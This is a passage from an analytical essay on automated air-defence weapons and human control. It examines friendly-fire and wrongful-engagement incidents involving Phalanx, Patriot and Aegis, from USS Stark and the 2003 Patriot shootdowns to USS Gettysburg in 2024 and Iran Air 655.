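Watts and Bode write that crews use automatic mode when they expect to have no time to deliberate. In February 1988, a US captain in the Persian Gulf had his gun set to automatic as a Silkworm anti-ship missile approached, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Probe Urged in Missile Firing Near U.S. Warship*. The captain, Smith, said he seldom ordered the whole crew to battle stations because they were exhausted after about eight hours and he had nobody to replace them. One good reason to use an automatic gun on a long patrol is that it doesn't tire.

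### Rounds that hit the wrong thing

On 11 October 1989, during a gunnery exercise in the Atlantic, rounds or fragments from the Phalanx of the cargo ship USS El Paso struck the assault ship USS Iwo Jima, killing its navigator, Lt. Cmdr. Timothy Kirtley, and hitting another sailor. The Navy confirmed within two days that they had come from El Paso's gun. A crew can prevent such an accident only by controlling the gun's surroundings, which here meant keeping other ships out of its arc of fire.

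Accounts differ about an incident on 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War. Iraqi forces fired a Silkworm missile at the battleship USS Missouri, and the British destroyer HMS Gloucester shot it down. Military Wiki's *USS Jarrett (FFG-33)* adds that the escorting frigate Jarrett had its Phalanx in an automatic mode, and that the gun locked on to Missouri's chaff, a cloud of metal strips released to mislead a missile's radar. Four rounds hit Missouri, 2 to 3 miles away, and injured nobody. Watts and Bode also describe a malfunction in automatic mode.

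The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri’s Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* says that Jarrett did not fire on the missile because it was out of range. This need not contradict the other accounts, in which Jarrett's gun fired at chaff. However, the Naval History and Heritage Command's short official account, *USS Missouri under Attack by Iraqi Silkworm*, does not mention Jarrett, so the hit on Missouri is less certain than the other incidents here. If it happened, the gun's speed test failed to exclude chaff, which drifts on the wind. Missouri's crew had switched her own four Phalanx guns from standby to automatic for the same missile, but those guns did not fire.

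The Japanese destroyer Yugiri shot down a US Navy A-6E attack aircraft on 4 June 1996 during a multinational exercise in the Pacific. The aircraft was towing a target for Yugiri's gunners, but the Phalanx locked on to the aircraft instead. Both crew members survived without serious injury, according to The War Zone's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane*.

The review board that investigated this accident concluded, as quoted by Watts and Bode, that the gun was in manual control and that the gunnery officer gave the order to fire before the aircraft had left the area the gun could engage. A human was in the loop and approved the wrongful engagement. An aircraft and the target it tows fly at the same speed on nearly the same course, so no test of speed or heading could have distinguished them. The safeguard was for the officer to wait until the aircraft had left that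 area.

### Phalanx on land

Stray rounds are a greater danger on land than at sea. The US Army began developing a land version, called Centurion, in 2004. By 2005 it was protecting places such as Baghdad's Green Zone, the fortified government district, against rockets, artillery shells and mortar bombs. The Army ordered more in a $205 million contract in 2019.

A ship's Phalanx fires solid armour-piercing rounds, and those that miss usually fall into the sea. Over Baghdad they would have fallen on homes, so by most accounts the land version fires explosive rounds that destroy themselves in flight, and fragments fall instead of whole rounds.

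Friendly aircraft are also harder to keep away. A ship's captain can often tell pilots to stay clear, but helicopters take off and land at the bases Centurion protects. Its crew therefore depends on whoever controls the local airspace to tell them what is flying and when the gun must hold fire.

### USS Stark: eleven minutes and no shot

On 17 May 1987, the frigate USS Stark lost 37 sailors without firing a weapon while patrolling the central Persian Gulf during the Iran-Iraq War. The Navy's formal investigation, released in response to a freedom-of-information request (U.S. Navy, 2018), reconstructs the evening almost minute by minute.

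| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 20:50 | The Phalanx operator leaves for the toilet without telling the officer in charge of the ship's defence |
| 20:58 | Stark's radar detects an Iraqi Mirage jet that other US forces have been tracking, and the captain goes to his cabin at about the same time |
| 21:03 | With the jet 43 nautical miles away, a petty officer asks to send it a radio warning, and the officer in charge tells him to wait |
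| 21:05 | The jet turns towards Stark at 32.5 nautical miles, and nobody notices |
| 21:07 | The pilot launches an Exocet, and the officer in charge notices the turn and sends for the captain |
| 21:08 | The pilot launches another Exocet while Stark's crew radio two warnings and arm the chaff launchers |
| 21:09 | A lookout reports an incoming missile, but the report does not reach the officer in charge, and both missiles hit |

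Stark's crew had 11 minutes from radar contact, four from the jet's turn and about two from the launch, while the Iron Dome commander near Zikim had five seconds. The speed of the attack alone does not explain why Stark's supervisors failed to defend the ship.

The Stark's watch expected the jet to fly past. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report*, Iraqi aircraft had flown 330 similar missions in the previous nine months and struck 40 ships, and US commanders worried mainly about mines and political incidents. The watch began collecting data for the report they would have to file about the aircraft. One operator had silenced the audible alarm for incoming missiles because it went off too easily and distracted him.

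Three days earlier, the destroyer USS Coontz had faced a similar approach. When the jet was 39 miles away, the crew asked the pilot to identify himself. They also turned the ship so they could aim its weapons at the jet, put a missile on the launcher and armed the chaff. They could reverse all of these steps if the jet flew away, which it did.

The captain, Glenn Brindel, told reporters that Phalanx was being switched from manual to automatic when the first missile hit (the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*). The investigation found that the gun was in standby throughout the attack and that nobody had switched it even to manual. The investigators' version is more reliable, since they cross-examined all the participants and Brindel was speaking three days after the attack.

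Brindel said he normally kept the gun in manual because in automatic it might shoot at low-flying aircraft that were not hostile. The industry sources thought a speed setting would have prevented this, but his worry was reasonable because a low-flying jet can be as fast as an Exocet. The worry justified using manual mode, in which the gun could have recommended firing but not fired by itself, though it did not justify leaving the gun in standby or its controls unattended.

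Automatic mode might not have saved the ship on its own. The crew had not fired the gun for calibration since 22 March, though this was scheduled monthly, and a badly connected wire had made it fail a test intermittently. The missiles also came in near the edge of the arc that the gun could cover, and Stark never turned to give it a better shot. The Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack* reported that the Navy still concluded that the ship's weapons, "if properly employed", could have prevented the first hit. Brindel disputed this and blamed the radars and electronics, but he and the officer in charge of the defence left the Navy.

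### INS Hanit: a threat nobody expected

On 14 July 2006 the Israeli corvette Hanit was about ten miles off the Lebanese coast when the armed group Hezbollah fired two missiles from the shore. One hit a merchant ship and the other hit Hanit's stern, killing four sailors. A missile flying at the Exocet's speed would have covered that distance in about a minute. The ship carried 64 Barak anti-missile missiles, a Phalanx, decoys and jammers, according to the U.S. Naval Institute (2006).

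The Israeli navy gave its first explanation the next day. Greenberg reports in *Inquiry* that the ship had an automatic interception system but that the navy had left it off because many Israeli aircraft were operating nearby. Officials said they had not known of any missile threat in the area and would otherwise have turned the system on.

Later reports put more of the blame on the crew. Globes, an Israeli business newspaper, reported that an investigation found the defences in standby, and that they had detected the missile but the problem was "cognitive". The Washington Examiner's *Don't Blame the Ship* quotes a report that an electronic warfare officer had switched the active defences to standby without telling the commander. The navy reprimanded the ship's commander and removed from his post the officer who had deactivated the Barak system, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Halutz won't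 oust Navy officers*.

Both explanations can be true. A fleet that expects many friendly aircraft and no missiles has little reason to insist on readiness, so one officer can turn a system off without anyone objecting. The state of the Phalanx is less certain than that of the Barak. The claim that it was working but in standby comes from a text reposted on the website StrategyPage.

### Deciding when to switch it on

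A commander who leaves the gun in automatic mode puts friendly aircraft at risk, and one who leaves it off puts the ship at risk. Counting only lives, automatic mode is the better choice when

q × L × s > N × p × C

On the left, q is the chance of a missile attack during the period, L is the number of people a hit would kill, and s is the chance that the gun stops the missile. On the right, N is the number of friendly aircraft that come within reach, C is the number of people aboard each, and N × p is the expected number of wrongful engagements, as in the earlier formula.

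Suppose L is 37, the number of deaths on the Stark, and the gun stops half of all attacks. Suppose also that ten friendly two-person jets come within reach during the day, and that the gun has a 1 in 1,000 chance of firing at each. The right-hand side is then 0.02 deaths, and automatic mode is worthwhile if the chance of an attack that day exceeds about 1 in 900. Apart from the 37 deaths and the two-person crew, these figures are illustrative, and the formula leaves out the diplomatic damage from shooting down another country's aircraft.

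The result depends heavily on q, which is estimated from intelligence and the commander's judgement of the situation. The Israeli navy put q close to zero off Lebanon. If q had been zero, leaving the gun off would have been right.

A commander can also lower N by keeping friendly aircraft away or by switching the gun on only for a suspicious approach. Phalanx's short range helps keep N low too. The gun can reach 5 km at most, so it can't hit an airliner cruising 10 km up. SeaRAM, a newer related system, uses Phalanx's sensors to launch missiles with an estimated range of 9 km. That range covers more than three times the area of sea and would bring more non-targets within reach.

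Bode and Watts would object that this moves the human decision too far from the target. They argue that automation has turned air-defence operators from active controllers into passive supervisors, with a role that is "minimal but impossibly complex". That description fits someone who has 14 seconds to veto a burst against a fast missile, but not the person who chooses the mode, who may have minutes or hours to weigh the threat against the risk to nearby aircraft. Human control at that stage can be substantial, but only if somebody makes the choice deliberately. On Stark the operator had left his post, and on Hanit the commander reportedly did not know what mode the defences were in. Both crews put too much trust in their own picture of the threat, not in the machine.

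### The Red Sea

The Houthis, an armed movement that controls much of Yemen, began firing missiles and drones at merchant ships and warships in the Red Sea in late 2023. US destroyers usually intercepted the missiles at eight miles or more. But on the night of 30 January 2024, a cruise missile came within about a mile of the destroyer USS Gravely before the ship's Phalanx shot it down, the gun's first use against a Houthi missile in the campaign, according to CNN's *US warship had close call with Houthi missile in Red Sea*. A senior defence official confirmed that Phalanx had intercepted the missile but would not explain why the ship's longer-range weapons had not done so, according to Military Times' *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (2024). Jan van Tol, a retired US Navy captain, suggested that the missile may have flown too low for the radar to detect it early.

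It is not known whether the gun was in automatic or manual mode. The announcement from CENTCOM (2024), the US command for the Middle East, did not mention the gun or its setting. At the Exocet's speed, a missile one nautical mile away is about seven seconds from impact. If the gun opened fire at 3.6 km, the engagement range that NavWeaps gives, it had between six and seven seconds to bring the missile down. An operator in manual mode would have had to act on the recommendation almost at once, so automatic mode seems likelier.

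Van Tol warned that the Houthi weapons had not been very advanced and that nobody had yet seen how crews would handle a coordinated salvo. Most interceptions had involved one or two targets. A crew that expects a salvo has more reason to use automatic modes and leave them on, even when its own aircraft are returning through the same airspace. Later in 2024, in the same campaign, the cruiser USS Gettysburg, which uses the longer-range Aegis combat system, shot down a US Navy jet.

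## Friendly jets taken for missiles: Patriot in 2003 and USS Gettysburg in 2024

A Phalanx gun endangers only what flies within a few kilometres of the ship. Patriot, the US Army's main air-defence missile system, and Aegis, the combat system of US Navy cruisers and destroyers, fire missiles much farther, through airspace that friendly pilots share. Commanders can reduce the risk by limiting the kinds of target that crews may fire at, but this protection depends on the computer classifying targets correctly. In the Iraq war of 2003, Patriot crews had permission to fire at only two kinds of missile, neither of which carries people. They still killed three aviators from their own side, because the computer labelled friendly jets as missiles and the crews fired at them.

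### An automatic mode from the nuclear age

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station. Its crew can run it in automatic mode or in semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must authorise each engagement. The operator can also abort a missile in flight.

Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s American system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Very little at that altitude could be mistaken for a warhead, and in a nuclear war the Army would have accepted some mistakes. Patriot works at lower altitudes, in airspace full of aircraft. Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had studied Patriot since the late 1970s, found its software "brittle", meaning unreliable in unusual or ambiguous cases. When Patriot entered service in 1984, the Army instructed units not to use automatic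 mode.

In the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq's Scud missiles left too little time for the semi-automatic mode, so Patriot crews switched to automatic. There were stories of close calls with friendly aircraft, but the Army came home confident in the system and kept using it in automatic mode.

### The Tornado

At 02:48 local time on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. The pilot had just begun to descend, at about 18,000 feet, when a Patriot missile hit the aircraft and killed both crew members.

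The Patriot crew had been watching for ballistic missiles. A symbol on their screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was coming straight at them. The system sent an identification, friend or foe (IFF) query and received no reply. The track met every criterion, so the crew fired, as their rules for self-defence allowed.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the eight contributory factors that the British board of inquiry named, including the classifier. The computer recognised anti-radiation missiles by their flight profile and other features, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria were very broad because they covered the many types available around the world, and a jet descending towards its base fitted them. The board thought the Army should have set much tighter criteria, based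 on the threat from Iraq.

IFF should have caught the mistake, but the Tornado's equipment had a fault that its crew did not know about, most likely a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. Ground staff had tested the encrypted mode successfully before the engines started, but the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any queries during the mission. The battery had not loaded the codes for the unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. The board counted this as a contributory factor too, although without power the Tornado's IFF might not have replied in either mode.

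The battery was also isolated because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew reached battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board thought a better picture of the surrounding airspace would probably have helped the crew recognise the Tornado as friendly.

The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, twelve times as long as the Iron Dome commander near Zikim had. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had focused on generic threats rather than false alarms. The British summary describes the crew as launching the missile, which suggests that someone approved the shot, but Hawley attributes both 2003 shootdowns to reliance on automatic mode. The mode may have made little difference, since a crew with that training had no obvious reason to reject the system's identification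 of the jet as a missile.

Ivor Caplin, a junior defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. Caplin (2004) listed contributory factors including the failed IFF, the broad criteria, and rules of engagement that were not robust enough to protect a friendly aircraft without a working IFF.

### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted another check before Patriot fired. They left the systems in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so nothing could launch until someone returned a launcher to ready.

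On 2 April, two US Navy F/A-18s were returning to their carrier past Karbala in central Iraq. A Patriot battery reported a missile to its command centre, which accepted the report. Seconds later, another battery closer to the front detected the same apparent missile and concluded that it was itself the target. The matching reports made operators at all three places "increasingly confident", according to the military findings quoted in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). A Patriot missile destroyed one of the jets and killed its pilot, Lt. Nathan White.

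The reports were probably not independent. Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how software contributes to military accidents, explains that Patriot radars operating close together and following the same aircraft could produce "ghost tracks" of ballistic missiles that did not exist. If that happened here, the battery that seemed to confirm the threat may have helped produce the false track.

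Accounts of how the launch happened differ. According to CENTCOM's summary, the command centre ordered the firing of two missiles. Hawley says the tactical director there gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. The batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. Near the end of its flight, the interceptor switched on its seeker to look for a ballistic missile and found the F/A-18 instead.

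Hawley's version is more convincing because it explains how the launch happened, while the CENTCOM summary does not explain how operators confused a jet with a much faster missile. Hawley's version also shows a flaw in the second look. Commanders had added a human decision but tied it to the launchers' status, and the director did not know or had forgotten that changing the status meant firing.

An Army board recommended reprimanding the director, finding that there was enough evidence after launch to abort the missile. Hawley calls this hindsight. A CENTCOM spokeswoman said in 2004 that no disciplinary action was warranted.

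### Two mistakes in 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, judged Patriot's missile defence in Iraq a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas, and none caused damage or deaths. Over the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each of those missiles.

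Two wrongful engagements in 41,000 sorties is an error rate of roughly 1 in 20,000. That is a good rate for a classifier, but it still produces a poor record when real targets are so rare. If N is the number of friendly flights, p the chance of a wrongful engagement on each, and M the number of real missiles engaged, then

share of engagements that are wrongful = N × p / (N × p + M)

With N × p equal to 2 and M equal to 9, the wrongful share of engagements is 18%. If Iraq had fired 100 missiles and the crews had engaged them all, the same error rate would have made the share 2%. An automatic mode can therefore suit a heavy missile attack but be dangerous in a war where almost everything in the sky is friendly. If the enemy never uses a type of weapon, M is zero for that type and every engagement of a target classified as one is wrongful, as with the Tornado, the only one of the eleven targets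 classified as an anti-radiation missile.

The rate of 1 in 20,000 includes only errors that ended in a launch. Ding reports that pilots feared flying near Patriots because the radars locked on to them so often. In a third incident, a Patriot radar locked on to a US F-16, and the pilot mistook the battery for an enemy system and fired a missile at it, but nobody died.

The Defense Science Board identified three shortfalls. The encrypted IFF mode had "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises, and the panel was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. Air-defence systems shared far less information than commanders assumed, which could leave a battery "very much alone". The operating protocol was largely automatic, and operators were trained to trust software that suited a different kind of war.

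The panel recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft and more operator control. A corridor lowers N without requiring anything of the operator, so it would help even when IFF fails. The Tornado had followed the published route, but the route's planners had not accounted for the positions of the Patriot batteries.

### How operators became monitors

In 2004 Maj. Gen. Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, asked the Army Research Laboratory how crews could be alert at the right moment in a job that was "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answered that the job itself was the problem.

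Operators of earlier systems took part in every engagement, which kept them familiar with the equipment and with what was in the sky. Automation turned them into monitors who had almost nothing to do for hours except watch more status indicators than before. When something unusual happened, they were slower to notice it and to work out what to do. Their skills also faded because the software did the work that would have kept them in practice. The change was especially abrupt with Patriot because its automatic mode was nearly all-or-nothing, with few points at which an operator could influence an engagement short of stopping it.

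After 1991 the Army reduced its crews' experience and training, on the common but mistaken assumption that a more automated system can be run by less skilled people. Hawley had warned against relying on automatic mode in a 1992 paper. Twelve years later, a technical specialist on the Army's investigating team told him that the paper had "predicted everything that happened" to Patriot in Iraq. US policy already required "positive human control" of such systems, but nobody had clearly defined it, and in practice it could mean little more than a person sitting at the console. Hawley concludes that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated.

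Ding doubts that better crews would have made much difference, because with unreliable IFF even experienced operators would have had little time or information to overrule the computer. Ding puts more of the blame on how the Army bought the system from Raytheon, its manufacturer, since crews could comment only after the design was almost complete. Testers had already found that Patriot might mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but the Army neither corrected the fault nor taught crews about it. Limited contact between developers and crews had also contributed to a failure in 1991, when a timing error stopped a battery from intercepting the Scud that killed 28 US soldiers at Dhahran. Specialists had written a fix but gave it low priority because they did not expect anyone to run the computer for so long without restarting it.

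The argument works better for the F/A-18 than for the Tornado. An operator cannot easily recognize a false track when another radar seems to confirm it. For the Tornado, the British board, which had the flight recorder and witness statements, concluded that a pause would probably have been enough to prevent the shootdown. A crew that knew about the fault found in testing would have had a reason to pause.

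The Army did change some things:

- It accepted that the system could be wrong and added more oversight of firing decisions.
- Training came to include cases like those of 2003, and instructors taught crews how to question the computer's labels.
- Control over firing moved to the Air Force, which after the F/A-18 withdrew Patriot's authority to shoot even in self-defence.

The last measure protected friendly pilots, but a ballistic missile often arrives before a battery can obtain permission to fire, so Hawley says the decision took Patriot "out of the fight". Luckily, Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles. As of 2017, the Air Force still held the authority to fire, the Army had not substantially lengthened training, and crews still moved on before they became expert. Similar mistakes continued to occur in tests, particularly when events did not follow the script.

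Hawley still supports automatic modes against large salvos, where a supervisor who interferes too much could do as much harm as one who trusts the system too much. He advises letting crews build trust from experience, situation by situation.

### How Aegis is supposed to protect friendly aircraft

Aegis connects a warship's radars, identification systems and missiles. Ding notes that Aegis can automate an engagement from tracking to the firing sequence, and crews can choose how much of that automation to use. The Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down the airliner Iran Air 655 in 1988.

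The system also checks automatically for friendly aircraft, as Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, describes in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*. Before any missile launch, the ship sends a coded query in Mode 5, the current encrypted form of IFF. If the target gives a valid reply, the system will not let the crew fire.

This works only if the reply gets through. On the night of 21 December 2024, USS Gettysburg was coordinating the air defence of the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea, while the Houthis attacked with drones and cruise missiles. According to Eyer, ships in such conditions must destroy anything they have not positively identified as friendly. That includes any friendly aircraft the ship fails to recognise.

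### Gettysburg's five minutes

The Navy published its investigation in December 2025. The times below are in GMT and come from an Air Force Times account based on the 152-page document. It was already 22 December in the Red Sea when Gettysburg fired.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 17:00 | Truman's aircraft take off to strike Houthi targets in Yemen |
| About 18:00 to 21:00 | Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, fails |
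| Later that evening | The Houthis respond sooner than expected, and commanders reassign strike jets to defend the ships, which surprises Gettysburg's captain |
| Shortly before 23:25 | Gettysburg's crew believe that all friendly aircraft have landed, and their system lists two returning Super Hornets as "unknown" |
| 23:25 to 23:26 | Gettysburg fires one missile at each jet, a lawyer on the strike group's staff notices friendly markings on a supposed missile, and someone calls over the radio, "Stop shooting at us" |
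| Until almost 23:30 | The strike group's battle watch captain gives no order to cease fire |

The first jet, an F/A-18F that had been refuelling other aircraft, was coming in to land. Its two crew members watched the missile climb and assumed it was meant for a drone. When it turned towards them, they ejected and survived. About a minute later, the crew of the other F/A-18F saw a missile change course towards them. They considered ejecting, but the pilot switched on the afterburners and decided to wait a moment longer. The missile's motor burned out, and the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind them. They landed safely on the carrier. Gettysburg's crew also targeted another Super Hornet but did not fire.

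Gettysburg's captain decided to shoot, so a human was in the loop. The public version of the investigation is heavily redacted, and the press accounts do not give the Aegis setting in use.

### What the screens left out

Several sources of information failed at once. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* lists repeated losses of Link 16 over the preceding days, several kinds of intermittent IFF fault, and a radar problem on the early-warning aircraft overhead. Gettysburg had also reduced its radar coverage while a helicopter landed, and restored it only shortly before the launches. The reduced coverage lowered the detection range in the decision-window formula for a track that needed a careful look. According to an account cited in Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025), the ship's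 identification systems failed an average of 11 times a day.

The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) says that no mechanical failures contributed to the shootdown. This is hard to reconcile with the article's own description of a malfunctioning IFF, or with the passage TWZ quotes, in which the investigators list the ship's "deficient condition" among the circumstances of the decision to fire. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis faults, and officials said the IFF problem affected other ships too.

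The watch team on duty did not know that the IFF was unreliable. The probability that a silent track is a missile depends on how often friendly replies fail. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 friendly jets and 100 missiles approach over a campaign, and that missiles never reply. If 1% of friendly replies fail, 10 jets are silent, and a silent track has a 91% chance of being a missile. If 20% fail, 200 jets are silent, and the chance falls to 33%. A crew that assumes a 1% failure rate when the true rate is 20% will be far too confident that a silent track is a missile, even if it reasons perfectly.

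Eyer, who wrote in February 2025 from the accounts of people familiar with parts of the event, goes further than the published findings. He says that software delivered with undisclosed faults delayed IFF replies, position reports from friendly aircraft, and identifications by the electronic warfare team. He also says that a separate network that would have recognised the jet was down, and that the ship had not reported the outage.

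### Nobody stopped the launch

By Eyer's account, one operator on Gettysburg received a valid IFF reply from the jet before the helicopter landing, and another identified it from its radar emissions. The second operator reported this by pressing a button, but the report got no further than the computer. Someone on the carrier said over the air-defence radio circuit that the jet was friendly, but not forcefully enough to be heard. One operator repeating aloud to the captain that the jet was friendly might have stopped the launch.

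The Navy calls that kind of intervention forceful backup. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists the lack of it as a cause, along with too little joint training and poor cohesion across the group. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that people up and down the chain of command missed warning signs, kept concerns to themselves and put too much trust in the information from the ship's systems.

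Gettysburg had operated with the strike group on only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown, so they had had few chances to learn to work together. The Navy had planned a ten-day exercise for the whole group but cut it to two days because it was short of refuelling ships. Gettysburg had no part in planning that night's strikes, and many in its combat information centre did not understand when aircraft would return. The watch was also changing over as the jets came back.

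The investigators concluded that the captain had low situational awareness and that the team could not help restore it. They found that the decision to fire was preventable at multiple levels and "neither reasonable nor prudent" (quoted in both Breaking Defense and the Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’*). Capt. Justin Hodges left command of Gettysburg in January 2025. Officials said that others lost their watch qualifications or faced further measures, but withheld the details. Vice Adm. George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he had failed to assess the accumulated risk.

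The verdict on the captain seems fair, since he could have learned how unreliable his identification systems were. But as in 2003, when the Army wanted to reprimand its tactical director, the last person to give an order took the clearest blame for faults that many others had left in place. The Navy at least addressed some of those faults with the Aegis repairs and 15 training initiatives.

### Would more time have helped?

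Waiting longer would probably have saved the Tornado, because its flight path was about to change and the computer would then have reclassified it. The crew already had a minute and only needed permission to use it. Waiting would have put the battery at risk if the target had been a real missile, but it becomes the better choice as real anti-radiation missiles become rarer.

Extra seconds would have helped the tactical director less in April, when the director had two reports of a ballistic missile and no contrary evidence. A track like that can be recognized as false only when the predicted impact fails to happen. A separate decision to fire would have been a better safeguard. In semi-automatic mode, readying the launchers would not have fired anything, and the director could have kept checking. But real missiles were coming too, and Hawley says ballistic missile engagements need more automation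 than that mode provides. A compromise would be to leave the battery in automatic mode and make the final approval a single, unmistakable command.

On Gettysburg, a few minutes of full radar coverage might have allowed the watch team to identify the first jet. But people on the ship and the carrier had useful information before the launch, and nearly five minutes passed after the radio call without a ceasefire order. Extra time helps only if someone uses it to question a target's identification, and the crew had not practised that enough. The ship could have avoided launching the missile at the second jet more simply, if it had stopped shooting as soon as anyone reported friendly fire.

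### Three F-15s over Kuwait

On 2 March 2026, the third day of the American war with Iran, three US Air Force F-15E fighters came down over Kuwait at about 7 am local time. All six crew members ejected safely. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) said that Kuwaiti air defences had mistakenly shot them down during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones.

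That sounded like another Patriot case, but suspicion shifted within a day. On 3 March, people familiar with the episode said that missiles fired from the ground were no longer the leading theory and that they believed at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18 was responsible, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*. CENTCOM declined to comment while its investigation continued. A former US fighter pilot told the magazine that the survival of all six crew members pointed to small heat-seeking missiles fired from behind.

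If the suspicion is right, a pilot chose these targets, not an automated air-defence battery. The pilot was probably fairly close, and may have fired at three aircraft of a type that the former pilot thought was hard to mistake for an Iranian one. Kuwaiti forces were tense because an Iranian drone had killed six US soldiers at a Kuwaiti port the day before. A person who controls every step of an engagement can still misidentify the target, so having an operator in full control instead of a supervisor would not by itself have prevented the other losses.

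The former pilot said that when an aircraft fails to answer an IFF query, a fighter pilot's next step is to fly closer and look at it, and that even then a missing reply does not justify firing unless the aircraft shows hostile intent. The Patriot crews in Iraq and the ship's crew in the Red Sea could not go and look, and their rules let a missing reply count towards a decision to fire.

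## Airliners shot down by air-defence crews: Iran Air 655 and Ukraine International 752

The crews that shot down Iran Air 655 in 1988 and Ukraine International 752 in 2020 could not inspect their targets up close. Each crew was on guard against an attack in airspace that airliners were still using, and mistook an airliner for an attacker. In both cases a person chose to fire. The two shootdowns killed 466 people.

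Some people conclude from these shootdowns that a human decision-maker is no safeguard under stress and that machines should do more of the work. Others blame designers and commanders for giving the crews a job they could hardly do well, and the authorities for letting airliners fly through the danger zone.

### Seven minutes over the Strait of Hormuz

On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz. After the attack on USS Stark the year before, the US military had told captains they could fire without waiting to be fired on. Intelligence had warned of an Iranian attack around the 4 July holiday, and Iran had just moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airport used by both airliners and the air force.

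Rear Adm. William Fogarty led the inquiry, whose report the U.S. Department of Defense published as *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). The times in the table come from that report, converted to Iranian time.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 09:45 | Iranian gunboats fire on Vincennes's helicopter |
| 10:13 | Vincennes opens fire on the gunboats |
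| 10:17 | Iran Air 655, an Airbus bound for Dubai, takes off 27 minutes late, and Vincennes's radar picks it up 47 nautical miles away |
| 10:19 | The ship begins sending radio warnings |
| 10:20 | An operator reports a military identification code, the crew label the track an F-14, and one of the ship's two main guns jams |
| 10:21 | The ship tells the regional US commander that it will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away, and the commander agrees but wants a warning first |
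| 10:22 | The aircraft passes 20 miles, and the captain, Will Rogers, holds fire |
| 10:23 | Operators report that the aircraft is descending |
| 10:24 | Rogers turns the firing key, and two missiles hit the airliner 8 miles from the ship |

Rogers had known of a possible air threat for nearly four minutes when he decided to fire, but he spent most of that time on the gunboats. Gen. George Crist, who headed US forces in the region, estimated that Rogers really had less than a minute to decide. A better radar would not have given Rogers more time, because the airport was close and the ship detected the aircraft almost as soon as it left the runway.

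### What the displays showed and what the crew believed

Vincennes recorded its radar and computer data on tape. Analysts at a Navy laboratory compared the tapes with what the crew had reported during the engagement or remembered afterwards.

| | Recorded data | Crew's reports and memories |
|---|---|---|
| Height near launch | About 12,950 feet and climbing | About 7,800 feet and descending |
| Speed near launch | 385 knots | About 445 knots |
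| Identification code | Only the type that airliners send, which military aircraft can also send | Also a military code linked to Iranian F-14s |
| Position | Inside a 20-mile-wide airway, about 3 miles from its centre | Not where airliners usually flew |

The military code probably came from another aircraft. The operator's panel sent identification queries to an area he chose, which did not move with the target. He left that area set over Bandar Abbas for about 90 seconds while the airliner flew away. Atmospheric conditions that day carried radio signals unusually far, so a military aircraft parked at the airport could have answered.

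The reported descent is harder to explain, because the display of the petty officer who kept calling it out showed the aircraft climbing. Two Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress unconsciously bend new data to fit what they already believe. Fogarty also thought that the petty officer might have read out the aircraft's decreasing distance and that others heard it as height. The officer advising Rogers on air threats could have checked his own console but did not, and the large screens that the senior officers shared could not show height.

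The crew may also have mixed up track numbers. Vincennes first numbered the airliner 4474, then switched to 4131, the number the nearby frigate USS Sides had given it. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, the computer reassigned 4474 to a distant US Navy jet. When Rogers asked about 4474, he heard that it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the Navy jet.

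Fogarty rejected a track mix-up because no two aircraft had shared the number 4131, but the suspected mix-up involves the airliner's old number, 4474. His own timeline shows an operator selecting track 4474 at 10:22, when the aircraft with that number was 110 miles away and flying at 448 knots. The tapes did not record what Rogers and his senior officers selected on their consoles. A mix-up would explain the overstated speed better than stress does, though it would not explain why the petty officer kept calling out a descent that his own display contradicted.

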